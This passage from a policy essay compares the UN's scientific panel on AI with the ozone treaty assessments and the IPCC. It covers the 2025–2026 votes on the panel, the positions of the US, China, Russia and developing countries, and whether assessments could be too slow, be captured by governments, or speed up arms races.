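They also agreed to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from expert panels. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member without further ratification. The table shows what happened next.

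| Scientific finding | Decision that followed |
|---|---|
| 1985: a hole has opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica, for reasons not yet settled | 1987, Montreal: halve the main CFCs by the end of the century |
| 1989: even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double | 1990, London: phase out CFCs by 2000 |
| 1991: ozone is also thinning outside the polar regions in spring and summer | 1992, Copenhagen: bring the date forward to 1996 for developed countries |

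Negotiators had to decide whether the existing limits were enough, and the scientists answered that question. A separate panel on technology and economics told the negotiators which substitutes were ready, so ministers could see that a ban was practical.

Commercial incentives and financial aid also helped persuade governments to act on the ozone assessments. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. At a 1990 meeting in London, governments set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. Without affordable substitutes and the fund, the same findings might have led to much weaker rules.

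Ozone scientists also had evidence that no government could withhold. In 2018 researchers used air samples to report that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had started to rise. A year later another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, but the AI panel can't examine an unreleased model without its owner's permission.

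### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

The IPCC gives governments a much larger part in writing its assessments. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hughes describes how the IPCC's 195 member governments decide to produce a report, elect the scientists who lead it, nominate authors, approve the outline and comment on drafts. Their delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line.

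Government delegates approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line and by consensus, so they have to accommodate any strong objection, if necessary by rewording or removing a passage. If they still can't agree, the IPCC explains the different views and records them on request. The full report does not go through line-by-line approval.

Hughes says this work gives governments a sense of "ownership" of the result. Officials learn the science by commenting on drafts, and ministries have a reason to agree on a position before the final meeting. The findings can then shape negotiations. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, was the basis for talks on the UN climate convention, and its later assessments of carbon dioxide and methane helped bring about collective targets for those gases.

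The IPCC's line-by-line approval is slow and gives opponents a chance to obstruct. At a meeting in 1995, observers saw a US industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, dealing with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay progress. The IPCC later stopped outside groups from intervening in the approval process.

Consensus can also make a report too cautious. While experts were preparing the 2007 report, new models suggested that the sea could rise much faster than earlier assessments had indicated. The method was too new for the experts to agree on the results, so they left the results out of the headline estimates. Pearce and Mahony suggest that it might have helped policymakers more to hear about such possibilities, even unlikely or disputed ones.

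Scientists can limit a report to what they all agree on even when governments don't have to approve it. No government had to approve the AI panel's first report, yet the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa described it as the minimum that all the members agreed on.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Global emissions have continued to rise since the IPCC began work in 1988, so its reports were not enough to stop the rise. They may still have slowed it, but nobody can observe what governments would have done without them.

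Governments' stated reasons are not much better evidence of whether a report influenced them. A minister may cite a report to justify a decision already made, or act on a report without mentioning it. A single event can also prompt both a report and a decision. The Security Council discussed AI two days after the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, but the breach itself was reason enough to hold the meeting.

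The most convincing evidence that governments act on assessments would be a decision that depended on a particular finding and came soon after it. The ozone treaty provides several plausible examples. The IPCC's first report is also a fairly good example, though its influence on later national policies is harder to separate from that of elections, energy prices and public opinion.

### The votes on the AI panel

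Three nuclear-armed states had voted against the panel on nuclear war, whereas the General Assembly created the AI panel without a vote in August 2025. But the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the AI panel's members in February 2026, when 117 states voted in favor and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. US diplomats objected to how the UN had chosen the members, and argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate AI governance.

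Russia, China and many American allies voted in favour. But 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, so the result is better evidence of how isolated the United States was than of how much other countries care about the panel.

A larger split followed in late November, when the Assembly's economic committee voted on a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's annual meeting on the subject. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on a UN press release. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

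The 57 votes against the draft were not votes to abolish the panel. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union, represented by Ireland, objected that the text broke with an earlier commitment and tried to sway a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had held the substantive talks. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

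Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Russia had removed the most problematic passages from the draft and had not meant to split the consensus. He accused some opponents of resisting the draft's emphasis on developing countries and its concern about a few states and companies controlling the technology. He described the draft's supporters as states that want a digital future without other countries and corporations dictating to them (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*).

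The reported objections are about legitimacy, specifically who speaks for the UN and on what terms. None disputes a scientific finding, so the panel could not answer them with better science. If support for the panel starts to look like support for Russia's position, Western governments may become warier of the panel, whatever its reports contain.

### Geneva in July, New York in September

The panel presented its first report to governments at the opening Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The report had come out less than a week earlier, so officials had little time to study its 58 pages and consult their ministries. The Dialogue led to a co-chairs' summary, which can record what governments said without committing them to anything.

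At the Assembly's High-Level Week in September, 128 of the 194 speeches in the main debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that concern about controlling AI was no reason to pause its development, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that the US government had made a similar case in June, when it urged countries to work through partnerships among free-market economies.

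France's foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 group of large economies when the UK chairs it in 2027, aiming for a single set of global safety standards. Before the meeting, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China backed the call, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head* (Roytburg, 2026).

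China is more comfortable with the UN as a place to discuss AI than with binding limits on its own companies. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026), and its ambassador asked the Council to give development and security equal weight. In October, China published a plan for UN-centred rules and more sharing of open-source AI with developing countries (Mills, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, 2026).

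Russia also prefers the UN, but wants national governments to keep control of decisions. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide how to keep AI under human control, and international talks to proceed by consensus. Two months later, Russia pushed its own draft to a vote in which 57 states were outvoted.

For many developing countries, which often negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77, access to the technology matters as much as safety. A UN advisory body found that 118 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. In November, Cuba said developing countries needed a real role in making AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. Pakistan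 asked the Security Council for guardrails to curb an AI arms race (Geo News, *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race*, 2026). The group does not vote as a bloc. Paraguay, a member, opposed both the panel's members and the Russian draft.

### Trump's changing statements

President Donald Trump's tone on AI risk changed several times in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 22 September he told the General Assembly that international oversight was a "globalist scheme" and said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

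In October, Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as reported in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

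These statements are hard to reconcile in detail, but they leave more room for American safety measures than for international ones. The administration has also been willing to deal directly with China. Before Xi visited Washington in September, the US Treasury secretary said the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation later described a narrow deal on such incidents. American officials could therefore privately consider a UN panel's findings useful while their government continues to vote against the panel.

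The hostility extends beyond AI. In October the Assembly voted 153 to 3 to adopt a declaration on preparing for pandemics, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, according to allAfrica. The declaration was not binding, and governments had expected to approve it by consensus. A new UN panel on engineered pathogens would probably meet the same resistance.

### Has any government acted on the panel's reports?

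When the panel published its first report in July, António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. In the five months since, governments have discussed the report in Geneva, heard from the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio in the Security Council, and argued over a resolution supporting the panel, but none of this has made an AI system safer.

When Miliband explained to the Council why governments had to act, he cited warnings from the heads of the AI companies. The incident deal between the United States and China followed a summer of breaches that officials could read about without the panel. The panel may still have influenced the debate in ways that are hard to see.

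Five months is a short time for any government to change a law, so this is only weak evidence against the panel. A better test is whether governments cite its findings when they write rules in 2027, for example at the British-led G20. Guterres wants governments to go further, and on 24 November he asked the Security Council to use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI and common methods for evaluating its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

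### Is the UN too slow?

The UN's critics can point to the IPCC's long assessment cycles and to how quickly AI is changing. Even an annual report would be too slow to help with attacks on newly discovered security flaws. A Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn such a flaw into a working attack, EconoTimes reported.

The AI panel's first report and its brief on the Hugging Face breach show that UN experts can write quickly. Governments are slower, because they meet once a year for the Dialogue and do not have to decide anything there.

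The ozone treaty had a better arrangement, because its members had already set a time to reconsider their limits and so could act on the 1989 assessment within a year. Governments could adopt a modest version of this for AI by agreeing to reply in writing to each annual report, saying which findings they accept and what they intend to do. The replies would need a deadline and some publicity, because when the UN invited governments to comment on its 1988 nuclear study, only five had answered by the following autumn.

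Speed matters less for some subjects. A study of how nuclear war would affect harvests will still be useful in five years. For fast-moving AI incidents, the UN would do better to support a system for governments to alert each other directly, and leave the slower work of explaining causes to the panel.

### Will powerful states ignore it or capture it?

The United States is already publicly ignoring the AI panel, and no vote in the Assembly can change that. This is a serious weakness because the country has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters. If the US government rejects a finding about American models, other governments can do little to make the companies respond.

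But the panel has other American audiences besides the White House. US states are writing their own AI rules, and California's governor was in New York the same week as the Council meeting. Companies also sell their models abroad, where regulators might use the panel's findings. And a report remains available to the next administration, or to the present one if it changes its mind after an accident.

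Governments could also capture an assessment panel. The AI panel is harder to capture than the IPCC in one respect, because delegates cannot block sentences in its reports. A government would have to influence it through nominations, donations or the decision on whether to renew it. Renewal is the hardest of these to protect, because scientists who hope to stay on the panel may hesitate to offend the states that decide whether it continues.

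A country that ignores the panel also gives up some of its ability to capture it, because the countries that stay engaged gain influence when a rival withdraws. American officials who fear that China will shape the UN's work on AI would make that more likely by boycotting the work.

### Would a smaller group do better?

A few capable states could share test results and warnings they would not give to all 193 UN members. They could also meet at short notice and would need fewer compromises. The US–China arrangement on incidents is a good example, because the two countries have the most advanced AI industries and both have an interest in knowing whether an attack was deliberate or an AI agent acted on its own.

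Smaller groups of countries have trouble agreeing on who belongs. The US government's preferred partnerships are for free-market economies, which leaves out China. A group of European states would leave out both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council that rivals have cooperated before when faced with a powerful technology (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026), but rivals would still need a forum in which to cooperate.

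A small group would also have little reason to publish what it learned. At the Council meeting, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face warned of an imbalance of power between a few countries and everyone else, according to Xinhua. He proposed requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents do. A private exchange between governments would leave that imbalance in place. Countries that were not told about a danger could not prepare for it or judge whether the group had exaggerated it.

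The ozone treaty suggests a way to combine the two. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in Montreal in 1987, and the fund later agreed in London gave poorer countries a reason to join. For AI, the most capable states could handle secret evidence and urgent warnings among themselves, while the UN panel published whatever was safe to release. The panel does not need to lead the global discussion of AI to do its main job, which is to inform people. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not driving that discussion but still had a place in it.

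### Could an assessment speed up an arms race?

A UN report that described a weapon as feasible and devastating could persuade governments or terrorists to build it. In a 1999 memo, reported by Alan Cullison in *The Atlantic* in 2004, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Those warnings contained no recipe, so removing technical details would not have stopped them from drawing al-Qaeda's attention.

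The danger is smaller when everyone already knows that the technology is powerful. Trump compares AI to the industrial revolution and describes a race with China, and Guterres says that today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-assisted targeting. A UN report on AI is therefore unlikely to alert any major government to something it has missed. But a report could reveal an obscure method for altering a virus, so a panel that discovered one should warn the relevant governments and laboratories privately.

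An assessment can also make a weapon less attractive. If it shows that a nuclear attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests, or that an engineered virus would spread back to the country that released it, leaders have a selfish reason to hold back. But honest assessors can't publish only the discouraging findings. They may conclude that a weapon would give its first owner a large advantage, and saying so could push rivals to build it faster.

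The safest course is to exclude military advantage from the question a panel is asked. A panel can study how a technology might harm civilians, including those of the country that uses it, without estimating how much it would help win a war. The AI panel is not allowed to study military AI, so its reports will not give armies an official estimate of what an AI weapon could do for them.
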